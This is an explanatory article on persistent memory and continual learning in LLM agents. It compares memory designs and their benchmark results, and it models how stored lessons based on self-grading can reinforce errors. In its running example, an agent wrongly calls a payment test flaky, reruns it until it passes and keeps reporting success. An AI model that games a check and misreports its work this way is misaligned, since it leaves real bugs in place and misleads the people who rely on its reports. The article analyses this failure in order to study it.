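# Continual learning and cross-session memory in LLM agents, and whether self-reflection reinforces their errors

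## How learning across sessions differs from managing one session's context

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text. An LLM agent is a system that runs such a model in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, software carries it out, and the result becomes input for the model's next step. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that a model alone can explain how to book a flight, while an agent goes through the airline's website, fills in the forms and completes the purchase.

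The harness is the software around the model that builds the text the model reads, executes the model's actions and stores whatever needs to be kept. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A session is one continuous run of an agent, which starts with a fresh context and ends when the harness discards that context. In most agents the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, stay fixed during use, so an agent that solved a problem yesterday has no record of it today unless the harness saved one. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) links agents' recurring errors to this lack of retained information.

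Persistent memory stores information outside the weights, where later sessions can read it. Its purpose is continual learning, which means improving over a sequence of tasks while keeping what was useful from earlier ones. An agent that forgets everything after each session loses useful lessons and can repeat old mistakes, but it cannot build on those mistakes. An agent with persistent memory can develop a self-reinforcing error, in which it stores a mistaken lesson, acts on it, and then either produces results that seem to confirm it or stops collecting the evidence that would refute it.

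### A failing test on Monday, the same repository on Friday

Suppose a coding agent is working on an online shop's code. On Monday it runs an automated test that checks whether the shop records each payment only once, and the test fails. Two parts of the program sometimes write the same payment at the same moment, and this bug makes the test fail in about one run out of three. The agent runs the test again, sees it pass, and concludes that the test is unreliable.

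Context management covers what the harness does to keep Monday's work inside the context window. Truncation drops the oldest messages. Summarising, often called compaction, replaces a long conversation with a short account of it. A scratchpad holds notes that the agent writes as it works. Any of these can help the agent finish Monday's job, but their contents are gone by Friday, when the agent returns to the repository with a fresh context. When the test fails again, the agent investigates from scratch. It may well make the same mistake, but nothing carried over from Monday makes that more likely, and it may look harder this time and find the double write.

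Even within one session these techniques lose information. In *Context engineering*, a tutorial from Anthropic, Isabella He (2026) tested them on a research agent that had to compare eight review documents on ageing, totalling about 330,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Without them, the context grew to 335,279 tokens. With compaction set to start at 180,000, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced everything the agent had read, and the agent wrote its final answer after two keyword searches, without reopening any of the documents. A check of the summary for six facts found all three of the main ones but none of the three obscure ones, which came from single cells in appendix tables. This was one run, and the check only searched for strings such as "18", which could match by accident, so the evidence that facts were lost is stronger than the evidence that others were kept.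 A gentler technique, tool-result clearing, deletes old file contents and command outputs but keeps the agent's requests for them, so the agent can fetch them again.

Now suppose the agent has persistent memory. On Monday it saves a note that the payment test is flaky and should be rerun until it passes. On Friday the harness loads the note into a new session's context. The test fails, the agent reruns it, and it passes, which seems to confirm the note. After a month the note appears to have worked many times, but the shop still records some payments twice.

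If the agent had written down the real cause instead, Friday's work might have taken minutes. Du (2026) argues for memory with a similar example in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*. Without memory, a debugging assistant rediscovers the directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build the previous Friday. An agent takes notes in the same way whether or not they persist. In the Anthropic tutorial, the agent has one tool whose notes last only for the session and, in some runs, another that writes to files a later session can open. Everything discussed below depends on such files.

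### What an update changes

A general rule for learning from experience comes from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), the paper behind a benchmark for such agents:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and s is the persistent state outside them, such as notes, rules and skills. The experience e records what the agent did and saw, along with any feedback. U is the procedure that turns experience into an update, such as running training or prompting the model to write down what it learned. The index n counts updates rather than tasks, because one task can lead to several updates.

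| Kind of learning | Weights θ | State s | What survives from Monday, apart from the edited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context management only | Same | Same | Nothing |
| Memory with a frozen model | Same | New | A note, rule or skill |
| Training on the agent's experience | New | Same | A shift in the model's behaviour |
| Training and memory together | New | New | A note and a shift in behaviour |

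Most agents in use today belong in the second row, where the rule reduces to (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). The third row covers supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good output, and reinforcement learning, which trains it on rewards.

The procedure U can also change. Persistent state may include instructions on how to check work or what to write down, and revising an instruction alters every later update. *Continual Learning Exam* treats such retained changes as recursive self-improvement, which it distinguishes from accumulating task knowledge. Errors in these instructions can also do more harm than errors in task knowledge. If the shop agent wrongly notes that one test is flaky, it misjudges that test, but if it notes that a single pass in five runs counts as success, it would judge all its later lessons by a lower standard.

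### Writing, managing and reading

Du describes agent memory as a cycle of writing, managing and reading, and puts it in two lines:

action = π(input, R(memory, input), goals)

new memory = U(memory, input, action, outcome, reward)

The policy π is the model with its prompt, R is the read step, and U covers both writing and managing. What the agent reads affects its actions, which determine what it can write. Du warns that because of this loop, one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

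Writing to memory starts from a trajectory, the raw record of the agent's actions and observations on one task. Luo and colleagues distinguish three levels: a system can store the trajectory nearly unchanged, store a reflection (a critique or correction of one trajectory) as a separate entry, or compare many similar trajectories and extract general rules. A self-reflection is the model's own written diagnosis of what went right or wrong, and an abstraction is a rule, summary, strategy or skill that the model infers from trajectories. In the shop example, Monday's full log is a trajectory, "the failure was only noise" is a self-reflection, and "payment tests in this project are flaky" is an abstraction. Du recommends that the write step also reject noise, merge duplicates, and tag each entry with its date, source and confidence.

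Managing covers what happens to entries between writing and reading. A harness may merge them, settle contradictions or delete what is out of date. When a model rewrites trajectories or earlier notes into abstractions, this is called consolidation. Du recommends that newer entries take priority over older ones and that a user's statement take priority over an agent's inference, which would at least let the shop's owner overrule the flaky-test note. Repeated summarising can also lose information, a problem called summarisation drift. Du imagines an agent with 50 interactions a day whose history is summarised three times in a week. An instruction from the first day, never to call the production database directly, survives the first round but is gone by the third. Du does not measure how often this happens.

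Reading from memory means selecting which stored entries enter the context. Some harnesses load a fixed file at the start of each session. Others search the store, usually for text that resembles the current input, but similar text is not always useful, and useful text is not always similar. For example, a user who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may share almost no words with the question. Fixed rules, the model itself through tool calls, or a policy trained with reinforcement learning can decide what to store, fetch or delete.

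### What changes when a note outlives its session

Monday's false belief about the payment test can last only until the session ends, even if a summary carries it through several compactions, but a stored note lasts until something removes it. In Du's example of the danger, an agent wrongly concludes that a certain call to an outside service always fails, avoids the call from then on, and so never sees the evidence that would overturn the belief. Du expects the harm to grow with the agent's lifetime, since one wrong reflection could influence thousands of later decisions. The argument is plausible, but it leaves out the corrections that a long-lived agent may also receive. In a later session, the test may fail ten times in a row, or a colleague may read the note and object.

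How far a stored mistake spreads depends on where the harness keeps it. A line in a project's memory file can affect every task in that repository, and a rule in the user's personal settings can affect every project on the machine. A change to the weights can affect anything the model does afterwards, including unrelated work. Memory is useful only if its lessons affect later tasks, so designers cannot remove the risk just by keeping lessons narrow. They can reduce the chance that an agent blindly applies a lesson from one setting in another, a risk Du lists alongside the self-reinforcing error.

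The agent also loses access to the evidence between sessions. During Monday's session, the output of the failing runs is in the context, or the agent can produce it again, so it could still notice that every failure involves a duplicate record. On Friday it has only a one-sentence lesson and no log. Luo and colleagues present this separation as an advantage of reflection because it frees the useful logic from the noise of the original trajectory. That holds for a correct lesson, but if the lesson is false, the agent has lost the means of checking it. As one remedy, Du discusses making the agent cite specific episodes for each reflection so that a person can audit it, but concedes that those episodes may be unrepresentative. For example, the agent could accurately cite three passing reruns to support the false claim that the payment test is flaky. If the lesson is stored in the weights, there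 is no sentence to inspect, and Du describes such memory as hard to audit and hard to delete from.

Stored knowledge can also become wrong over time, even if the reasoning behind it was sound. During one session, the environment mostly changes only through the agent's own actions. Over weeks, it changes for other reasons too, and a change that makes some earlier knowledge false is called concept drift. For example, a correct note about the double write becomes misleading once a colleague fixes it, and stored examples of how to call an outside service stop working when its interface changes. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge often fails with no visible sign, because it still resembles the question closely enough to look relevant.

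Finally, the two activities need different measures of success. Context management works if the agent finishes its task at an acceptable cost without losing details it needed. Success by that measure does not show that the agent has learned. *Continual Learning Exam* argues that persistent state gives a workflow continuity but does not by itself establish that experience has made the agent more capable. Good recall is not enough either. Du reports that models with near-perfect scores on a test of conversational memory scored between 40 and 60% on tasks whose later parts depended on earlier ones.

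The gain from learning is a system's score with accumulated experience minus the score of a stateless baseline, which is the same system run on the same tasks with nothing carried over. A score that rises over a sequence of tasks is weaker evidence of learning, since the later tasks may be easier. Who does the scoring also matters, because the shop agent reports success every Friday and its own reports therefore can't show whether it has learned.

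### Keeping the old while taking in the new

The older research on continual learning was about neural network weights. A network spreads what it has learned over shared weights, and training on a new task adjusts them to reduce the error on the new examples. This adjustment doesn't protect performance on the earlier task, which can collapse. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and *Continual Learning Exam* traces its demonstration to 1989 work on sequential training.

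Around 2016 and 2017, researchers developed several ways to reduce forgetting in deep networks. Replay mixes examples from old tasks into the new training. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and distillation trains the updated network to reproduce the old one's outputs. Other methods add new parts to the network for new tasks, and more recent ones leave the main network unchanged and train small sets of extra parameters. All of these methods face a trade-off, usually called the stability–plasticity dilemma, in which the more freely a network changes, the faster it learns new tasks and the more it forgets old ones.

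Freezing the weights prevents catastrophic forgetting in its original sense, but the same dilemma arises in the memory store. The context has limited room, so a new note can displace an old one, and consolidation can blend two precise notes into one vague one. Keeping everything does not solve the problem, as Luo and colleagues cite research in which unrestricted memory growth hurt performance because errors spread through the store. Forgetting can also occur when both weights and notes are intact. The shop agent's model may be able to find two colliding writes, but it does not look for them because the note about the flaky test has already led it to pursue something else.

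Stability can preserve false lessons, because a system that resists revising its old notes in light of new evidence also keeps the mistaken ones. Rewriting notes readily may remove a mistake quickly, but it may also delete a rare fact that the system needs.

### Where the feedback comes from

Every update depends on some signal about whether the attempt succeeded. Luo and colleagues classify reflection by whether that signal comes from the model's own introspection, the environment, or other agents. Dividing these sources more finely and ranking them from most to least independent of the agent helps show how easily an agent could confirm its own errors.

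1. Ground-truth labels. Someone fixed the right answer in advance, and nothing the agent believes can alter it. Benchmarks have such labels; everyday work rarely does.
2. Executed tests. A computer runs a check and reports a pass or a failure. The agent gains influence if it wrote the test itself, or if it can rerun the test until it likes the result.
3. Environment outcomes. The build crashes, or the customer's order arrives. These events are real, but they may come late and have several possible causes, and the agent sees only the outcomes of actions it actually took.
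4. User corrections. People catch mistakes that no test covers. They correct only what they notice, though, and their silence does not mean approval.
5. Another model's verdict. A second model did not make the attempt, but it may share the first one's blind spots, and it may have only the agent's own account to go on.
6. The agent's own verdict, or self-grade. The misunderstanding that spoiled the attempt can also spoil the grade.

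External feedback is any signal that the agent's model did not produce. If the second model in the fifth place is the same model under another prompt, its verdict counts as a self-grade. The grader in *Continual Learning Exam* is a mixed case. It is an agent, but it checks each submission against criteria that human experts wrote, which makes it more independent than a model that gives a general opinion. Independent feedback is not always accurate, since a hurried user can be wrong about something the agent judged correctly.

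An agent can know whether an attempt succeeded without knowing why. In the shop, the feedback came from an executed test, and it accurately showed that the program worked on some runs and failed on others. But the agent saved its own interpretation of those results to memory. A system can therefore receive good external feedback and still rely on self-reflection to decide what lessons to draw from it.

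### What current products keep between sessions

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of persistent memory in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as of mid-2026. Users write CLAUDE.md files, which contain standing instructions such as coding conventions and build commands. The model writes the other kind, auto memory, which contains notes it makes as it works, such as debugging insights and preferences. Each session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the auto memory index file, whichever is less, and the model opens more detailed files when it needs them. Auto memory is on by default, but users can turn it off. Both kinds are plain text that users can read, edit or delete.

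The two files draw on different feedback. Anthropic advises users to add a line to CLAUDE.md when the model makes the same mistake a second time, or when a code review catches something the model should have known, so those lines tend to record human corrections. Auto memory also records the user's corrections, but it adds the model's own conclusions about what it found. A note qualifies for saving if it would be useful in a future conversation, and the shop agent's line about the flaky test would easily qualify. The harness loads both files as context, and the model may fail to follow good instructions as well as bad ones. Saving an instruction to CLAUDE.md also helps within a session, because the harness rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk after compaction, while an instruction that the user gave only in conversation may be lost.

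According to OpenAI's *Memories* (May 2026), memory in its coding agent, Codex, is off until the user enables it. A background process turns conversations into local files after they have been idle for a while. The files include supporting evidence from those conversations as well as conclusions. Users can inspect the files, but OpenAI advises against relying on hand edits as the main way to control memory. One setting prevents conversations that used web search or certain outside tools from becoming memories.

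In ChatGPT, OpenAI has moved from separate notes towards continual consolidation. OpenAI acknowledges in *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, that the "saved memories" of 2024 tended to go stale. A background process now draws on many conversations and updates the memory over time, so that in August a trip planned for July is recorded as one the user took. Users can correct or delete items on a summary page. However, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary does not show everything that ChatGPT may draw on, and deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

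Anthropic offers a similar process to developers who build their own agents, still as a research preview in mid-2026. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the process is needed because a memory store accumulates duplicates, contradictions and stale entries over many sessions. A "dream" reads the store and up to 100 past session transcripts, then writes a new store. It leaves the old store unchanged, so the developer can compare the two and discard the new one. It also leaves the transcripts unchanged, so a person or a later dream could still find the duplicate payment in Monday's log.

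## Memory designs and the gains their authors report

Most of the evidence that agents learn from experience comes from the people who design their memory systems. They report how much an agent with memory outscores a stateless baseline on a benchmark, which grades the final results independently of the agent. But only some agents find out whether each attempt succeeded before they write a lesson from it, while others have to judge that themselves.

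### Retries, skills and shared rules

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) lets agents learn from failure without training. After a failed attempt, a model reads the trajectory and writes a short critique, for example that the agent should have found the lamp before looking for the mug. The agent then retries the same task with the critique in its context. The memory holds only the last one to three critiques.

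The way attempts were judged varied by task. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the environment signals when a chore is complete. A hand-written rule triggered a critique when the agent took more than 30 actions or kept repeating one action with the same result. Over 12 rounds of retries, the agent completed 130 of 134 chores, and Shinn and colleagues report that it outperformed an agent that retried without critiques by 22 percentage points. On HotPotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, software compared each answer with the correct one between attempts. The accuracy of an agent using GPT-4 rose from 39% to 51% on 100 questions.

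Results were less consistent on programming tasks, where the agent wrote its own tests and stopped as soon as its code passed them. Accuracy rose from 80 to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80 to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

A further trial on 50 hard programming problems in Rust measured the effects of the tests and the critiques separately. The plain model solved 60% of the problems and the full method 68%. With tests but no critiques, the score stayed at 60%. With critiques but no tests, it fell to 52%. Shinn and colleagues explain that the agent could not tell when its code was already right, so it kept making harmful edits. The drop is only four problems, but it is an early hint that written critiques can do harm when the agent has no check on its work.

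Reflexion's critiques help only with the task they were written for. *ExpeL* (2023) therefore looks for lessons that carry over to other tasks. The agent retries training tasks as in Reflexion. A model then compares the failed and successful attempts, writes general rules, and votes them up or down as more attempts come in. Every later prompt contains the whole list of rules.

*Voyager* (2023) stores programs instead of advice. Its agent plays Minecraft and has up to four attempts at each task it sets itself. A critic, which is another prompted language model, judges from the state of the game whether the task succeeded. The program joins the skill library, where the agent can fetch it for later tasks, only if the critic decides that it did.

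### ACE: adding entries instead of rewriting the whole memory

A memory can also fail by losing correct lessons. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, give an example from Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier design in which a model rewrites its entire memory after each task. They ran it on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs that an agent does by writing code for simulated apps such as email, payments and music. After 60 tasks, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory. This is a single case, chosen to illustrate the problem, and it does not show how often such collapses happen.

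Their own design, ACE, stores memory as a "playbook" of separate entries, each with an identifier and counters for how often it helped or harmed. One entry, for example, is advice to try the phone number instead of the email address as the username if a login fails. The same model plays three roles under different prompts. The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its context, the Reflector diagnoses what went wrong, and the Curator proposes new entries. Ordinary code then adds those entries and removes near-duplicates, so the model never rewrites the memory itself.

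An example in the Reflector's prompt shows how much its diagnosis depends on feedback. Asked to add up the money sent to roommates, the agent searches the payment descriptions for words such as "rent" and "utilities" and gets 79. The correct total is 1,068. The Reflector can infer from this gap that the agent should have looked up the roommates in the phone's contacts. Without the correct total, 79 would look reasonable, and the Reflector might have recommended the keyword search as a shortcut.

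On AppWorld, ACE's playbook raised the average score of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4%. The average covers four scores for completed tasks and completed groups of related tasks. The playbook was built from training tasks, with correct solutions available to the Reflector. Putting worked examples in the prompt gave 46.0%, and GEPA, a method that repeatedly revises one set of instructions, gave 46.4%. Most of ACE's gain seems to come from accumulating playbook entries, since a version without the separate Reflector and without repeated passes over the training tasks still reached 55.1%.

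When Zhang and colleagues also withheld the correct solutions, the average fell only slightly, to 57.2%. They accurately describe this as learning without labelled supervision, but the agent still got external feedback from running its code in the simulated apps and seeing whether it worked. The published prompt also has a field for the results of the task's unit tests, which would be a much stronger signal than an error message.

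ACE can build its playbook during the test, updating it after each task. Its main reported score in this setting is 59.5%, against 51.9% for Dynamic Cheatsheet, but ACE began that run with a playbook from the training tasks. Starting with an empty one, it scored 56.1%, a lead of about four points instead of nearly eight.

Two benchmarks based on company filings, FiNER and Formula, come closer to testing reflection by itself, because the agent does not act in an environment that could reveal its mistakes. In FiNER, the model labels items in a filing with one of 139 categories, and in Formula, it extracts values from a filing and calculates with them.

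| Updating during the test, accuracy in % | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| ACE, with correct answers | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE, without them | 67.3 | 78.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, with correct answers | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, without them | 68.3 | 62.5 |

Without correct answers, three of the four combinations ended below the baseline. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading signals can pollute the playbook when reliable feedback is missing. The exception was ACE on Formula, which gained 11 points without answers, slightly more than it gained with them. This may be because a model notices a calculation error more easily than a wrong choice among 139 similar categories, but the experiment did not test that.

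### Storing only the attempts that worked

The agent in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) reuses its past successes as examples, without any reflection or written lessons. When the environment confirms that an attempt reached its goal, the harness stores the whole trajectory. It discards failures. At each step of a new task, the agent retrieves the six to ten stored trajectories that most resemble its current situation. *Building Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Sarukkai and Zhang) describes the same loop in general terms, with a verifier that checks each attempt before anything enters the database.

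They leave out failures because of a problem known in reinforcement learning as credit assignment. A failed attempt may contain twenty sensible steps and one bad one, and the agent would have to identify the bad step before it could learn anything.

The baseline was the same agent with a fixed set of 4 to 18 human-written examples. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 73% of ALFWorld chores. Adding the agent's own successes from 3,500 training tasks raised this to 89%, and those from the first 100 tasks raised it to 84%. The baseline reached 88% with the larger GPT-4o. Adding the agent's own successes helped less on InterCode-SQL, where the agent queries databases (75% to 79%), and on Wordcraft, a puzzle game about combining elements (55% to 64%).

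Sarukkai and colleagues ran each experiment five times, and the runs diverged noticeably even though the procedure was identical. Early examples steer the agent towards certain solutions, which then become the next examples, so small differences grow. They used this divergence to improve the memory. Five copies of the agent build separate databases, and after 10 tasks, 20, 40 and so on, the harness replaces the worst-performing database with a copy of the best.

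They also found that some successful trajectories caused failures when the agent reused them. An attempt can reach its goal despite a bad decision, and a later agent may copy the decision. So even a perfectly reliable verdict on the whole attempt does not guarantee that every step in it is worth repeating. To find the harmful examples, they gave each trajectory τ a score based on what happened after the agent retrieved it:

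Q(τ) = Σᵢ oᵢ fᵢ(τ) / Σᵢ fᵢ(τ)

Here i indexes the later tasks in which the agent retrieved τ, oᵢ is 1 if task i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ(τ) is the number of times the agent retrieved τ during task i. A trajectory retrieved four times in a task that succeeded and once in a task that failed scores 0.8. For each training task, the final database keeps only the trajectory with the highest score. Combining this selection with the competition between databases reached 93% on ALFWorld and 82% on InterCode-SQL. On Wordcraft, selection alone worked better and reached 72%.

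This score can identify a mistaken lesson already in memory, which ACE's helpful and harmful counters are also meant to do. It works because the environment supplies every oᵢ. If the shop agent instead used its own reports of success to rate its note about the flaky payment test, the note would score a perfect 1.

### Experiential Reflective Learning: the same design with and without a verdict

In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026) also use written lessons. Their agent attempts each task once, learns from the environment whether it succeeded, and writes an analysis with a guideline that says what to do and when. For each new task, a model picks the 20 most relevant guidelines to include in the agent's prompt. They also measured what happens when the feedback about success becomes unreliable.

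They tested the method on Gaia2, which simulates a phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. The agent gathered guidelines from 244 tasks and then attempted 76 new ones with the same apps but different contacts, files and events. GPT-5-mini succeeded on 48.3% of the new tasks without guidelines and 56.1% with them, averaged over three runs. Part of this gain may be due to the stronger GPT-5.2, which chose the guidelines. When a small text-similarity model chose them instead, the score was 53.3%. On a customer-service benchmark, the score rose only from 36.7% to 38.0%.

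In one case, the agent had failed to reschedule an event because it created a new one and left the original in the calendar. The guideline was to delete the original as well. When a user later asked it to replace several wine tastings, the agent cited the guideline and deleted each old event after creating its replacement.

Another guideline, to look up email addresses before sending a message, is useful, but the diagnosis behind it is doubtful. A user had asked the agent to order a craft kit, move a dinner, email the guests and remove some saved properties. The agent first tried to send the email to names instead of addresses, got an error, looked up the addresses and sent it successfully. The environment then reported that the whole task had failed. The agent blamed the email error, although it had already corrected it, and the real cause may well lie in one of the other requests. If so,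 the agent has learned nothing about the mistake that made the task fail.

Using raw trajectories as examples did not help on Gaia2, where they gave 46.4%, slightly below the baseline. They had worked well for Sarukkai and colleagues on ALFWorld, probably because its chores closely resemble one another and the agent could pick fresh examples at every step from a much larger store. Failed attempts were also worth keeping, since guidelines drawn from them alone gave 58.9%, compared with 49.9% for guidelines from successes alone.

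In the main experiment, the agent wrote all its guidelines before using any of them. Allard and colleagues also tried a version closer to everyday use, in which the agent used its guidelines while still adding new ones. This agent did better on the tasks it was learning from but reached only 50.7% on new tasks. Allard and colleagues suggest that guided attempts fail less often and in a narrower range of ways, so the later guidelines miss mistakes that an agent new to the tasks would make. The verdicts in this version were all correct, so lessons shaped by earlier lessons can be less useful even when the agent knows which attempts failed.

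Finally, they withheld the environment's verdict, so the agent had to judge its own success before writing each guideline. It judged correctly 70% of the time and scored 51.2% on the new tasks, 2.9 points above the baseline. The gain was 7.8 points when the environment gave the verdict, so wrong self-grades reduced it by more than half.

### ReasoningBank: learning from self-judged successes and failures

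In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the agent works through a stream of tasks with no correct answers available, judges each attempt itself, and stores lessons from both successes and failures. The example below follows one lesson from an earlier task to a later one. The later task, about a first purchase, comes from the paper, and the earlier one is invented to show where such a lesson could come from.

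1. A customer asks a shopping agent how many orders they have ever placed. The agent opens the account page, counts five rows in the "Recent Orders" table and answers "five".
2. The same model, now under a judging prompt, reads the request, the agent's reasoning and actions, the final page and the answer. The prompt asks it to check whether the agent did enough to support its answer. It notices that the table lists only recent orders and returns "failure".
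3. A third prompt, written for failed attempts, asks for the cause and a way to prevent it. The model can write up to three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. One has the title "Check the full history" and advises opening the complete order list whenever a question covers all past purchases.
4. The harness adds the item to the store along with the request and the trajectory. It also computes an embedding of the request, a list of numbers that lets it find similar requests later. It never merges or deletes items.
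5. Later, the customer asks for the date of their first purchase. The harness finds the past request with the most similar embedding and puts its items in the prompt, with an instruction to discuss whether each one is useful before acting.

In the paper's example, the agent without memory looked only at the recent orders and gave the date of the latest purchase. The agent with memory went through the full history and found the first purchase.

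If the model had returned "success" in step 2, it would have been prompted to explain why the approach worked, and the stored item might have recommended the "Recent Orders" table as a quick way to answer questions about past purchases. On the question about the first purchase, the agent would then follow this advice and give the wrong date. The judge is the same model and could easily miss the problem again, in which case the store would hold two items recommending the table.

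Despite this risk, the reported success rates rose on both benchmarks. WebArena tests agents on working copies of a shop, a shop's administration pages, a forum and a site for software projects. Across 684 tasks, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.6 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 3.4. The agents also needed fewer steps. Two earlier kinds of memory, which used the same retrieval but stored only raw trajectories or routines from successful attempts, raised success rates less and sometimes lowered them.

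Ouyang and colleagues found that the judge's verdicts were right on 72.7% of the 187 shopping tasks, which leaves about 51 mislabeled. They then replaced it with simulated judges that gave the correct verdict with a fixed probability, from 50% to 100%. Perfect verdicts worked best, but the agent's success rate hardly changed between 70% and 90% accuracy. They conclude that the method is robust to errors in the verdict.

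The simulation supports that conclusion for random errors, but self-grades may fail differently. If a simulated judge that is wrong at random 30% of the time approves a bad approach once, it will probably reject it the next time. A model that misunderstands the "Recent Orders" table, however, can approve the same mistake every time. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the grades models give their own work are systematically too high, and argues that a judge helps only if its errors differ from the agent's. The result with the real judge is more informative here because that judge's errors were not simulated. The agent still solved about 20 more of the 187 shopping tasks than it did without memory.

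In other experiments on the shopping tasks, the agent scored 46.5% when it stored lessons only from attempts it judged successful and 49.7% when it also stored lessons from those it judged failures, a difference of about six tasks. Its score fell from 49.7% to 44.4% when its prompt included the items from four past attempts instead of one.

Ouyang and colleagues also let the agent attempt each task five times and write its lessons by comparing the attempts. This raised the overall WebArena score for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.8% to 51.8%. If four attempts produce one date and the fifth produces another, the disagreement suggests an error, which a single attempt could not do. Comparing attempts would still miss a mistake that all five share.

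### Which gains depend on outside feedback

The table sorts the main results by what told the agent whether an attempt had succeeded.

| Source of the verdict | Design | Benchmark | Baseline (%) | With memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Reflexion, retrying the same questions | HotPotQA | 39 | 51 |
| Correct solutions | ACE | AppWorld | 42.4 | 59.4 |
| Results of running the code | ACE | AppWorld | 42.4 | 57.2 |
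| Environment | Sarukkai and colleagues | ALFWorld | 73 | 93 |
| Environment | Experiential Reflective Learning | Gaia2 | 48.3 | 56.1 |
| Tests the agent wrote | Reflexion | HumanEval | 80 | 91 |
| Tests the agent wrote | Reflexion | MBPP | 80 | 77 |
| The agent's own model | Experiential Reflective Learning | Gaia2 | 48.3 | 51.2 |
| The agent's own model | ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash | WebArena | 40.5 | 48.8 |
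| The agent's own model | ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 34.2 | 38.8 |
| The agent's own model | ACE | FiNER | 70.7 | 67.3 |
| The agent's own model | ACE | Formula | 67.5 | 78.5 |

The results that depend on correct answers, running code or the environment show that an agent can make good use of reliable feedback, usually by writing its own lessons from it. They do not show that unsupervised reflection works. Reflexion's programming results are an intermediate case, because the agent wrote the tests itself.

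The results in which the agent judged its own work count in favour of unsupervised reflection, and ReasoningBank's are the strongest evidence. They cover three models and several hundred tasks, and the agent used earlier lessons while producing new ones, so errors had a chance to reinforce themselves. The self-graded gain on Gaia2 is weaker evidence because it is only about two tasks out of 76, and the agent wrote all its guidelines before using any, so earlier guidelines could not influence later ones. ACE's results without access to correct answers are mixed.

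All these figures come from the designers' own tests, mostly on models that newer ones have since surpassed. Chance may also affect the results more than is apparent from a single score. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites work by Ye and colleagues in which the results of two memory-based methods varied widely between repeated runs and with the order of the tasks.

An average can also hide errors that reinforce themselves. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReasoningBank's gain on WebArena is about 57 more tasks solved out of 684. The reported gain would be the same whether the agent solved 57 extra tasks and lost none, or solved 100 extra but, because of false lessons it kept confirming, failed 43 that the baseline solved.

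## Mathematical models of how a stored error can grow

A self-reinforcing error can survive because the agent avoids evidence against it or because the agent grades the results of acting on it as successes. Simple models show how far each process can go and what to measure in real agents to find out whether it goes that far.

### A working tool banned after bad luck

Du's agent that stopped calling a working service is an example of avoidance. Suppose an agent has 50 tools that each work 70% of the time, and it permanently bans any tool that fails its first two tries. The chance of two failures is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the agent would ban 4.5 tools on average.

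An agent loses undeserved trust in a tool more easily than undeserved distrust, because it keeps using a tool it trusts and sees the failures. A tool that works only 30% of the time has a 9% chance of succeeding on its first two tries, but ten more calls will produce about seven failures.

This asymmetry biases the agent's estimates even though every observation was accurate. If the agent rates each 70% tool by its observed success rate, the banned tools stay at zero and the others approach 70%. The average rating settles at 0.91 × 70%, or about 64%.

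*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. The paper offered it as another explanation for caution and resistance to change in people and organisations, which researchers usually attribute to traits such as a dislike of uncertainty. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* later showed that the bias arises even if the learner never abandons an option but only tries it less often when it looks worse. Suppose a tool works 70% of the time, and an agent calls it nine more times if the first call succeeds but only once more if it fails. The agent's rating of the tool then averages 73% after a first success and 35% after a first failure, or about 62% overall.

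The number of bans depends heavily on the exact rule. If the agent bans a tool after two failures in a row at any time, not only at the start, it will eventually ban all 50 tools, each after about 14 calls on average. Requiring three failures in the first three tries would cut the expected number of bans from 4.5 to about 1.4, but the agent would waste more calls on tools that are broken. The harm also depends on the alternatives. Losing a tool that works 70% of the time does no harm if another does the same job 90% of the time, but it lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points if the best substitute works half the time.

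Du suggests letting unconfirmed lessons expire, lowering confidence in them over time, and testing stored beliefs against counterexamples. Even occasional retests would help a lot. If one success lifts the ban on a tool that works 70% of the time, the tool returns to use after about 1.4 retests on average.

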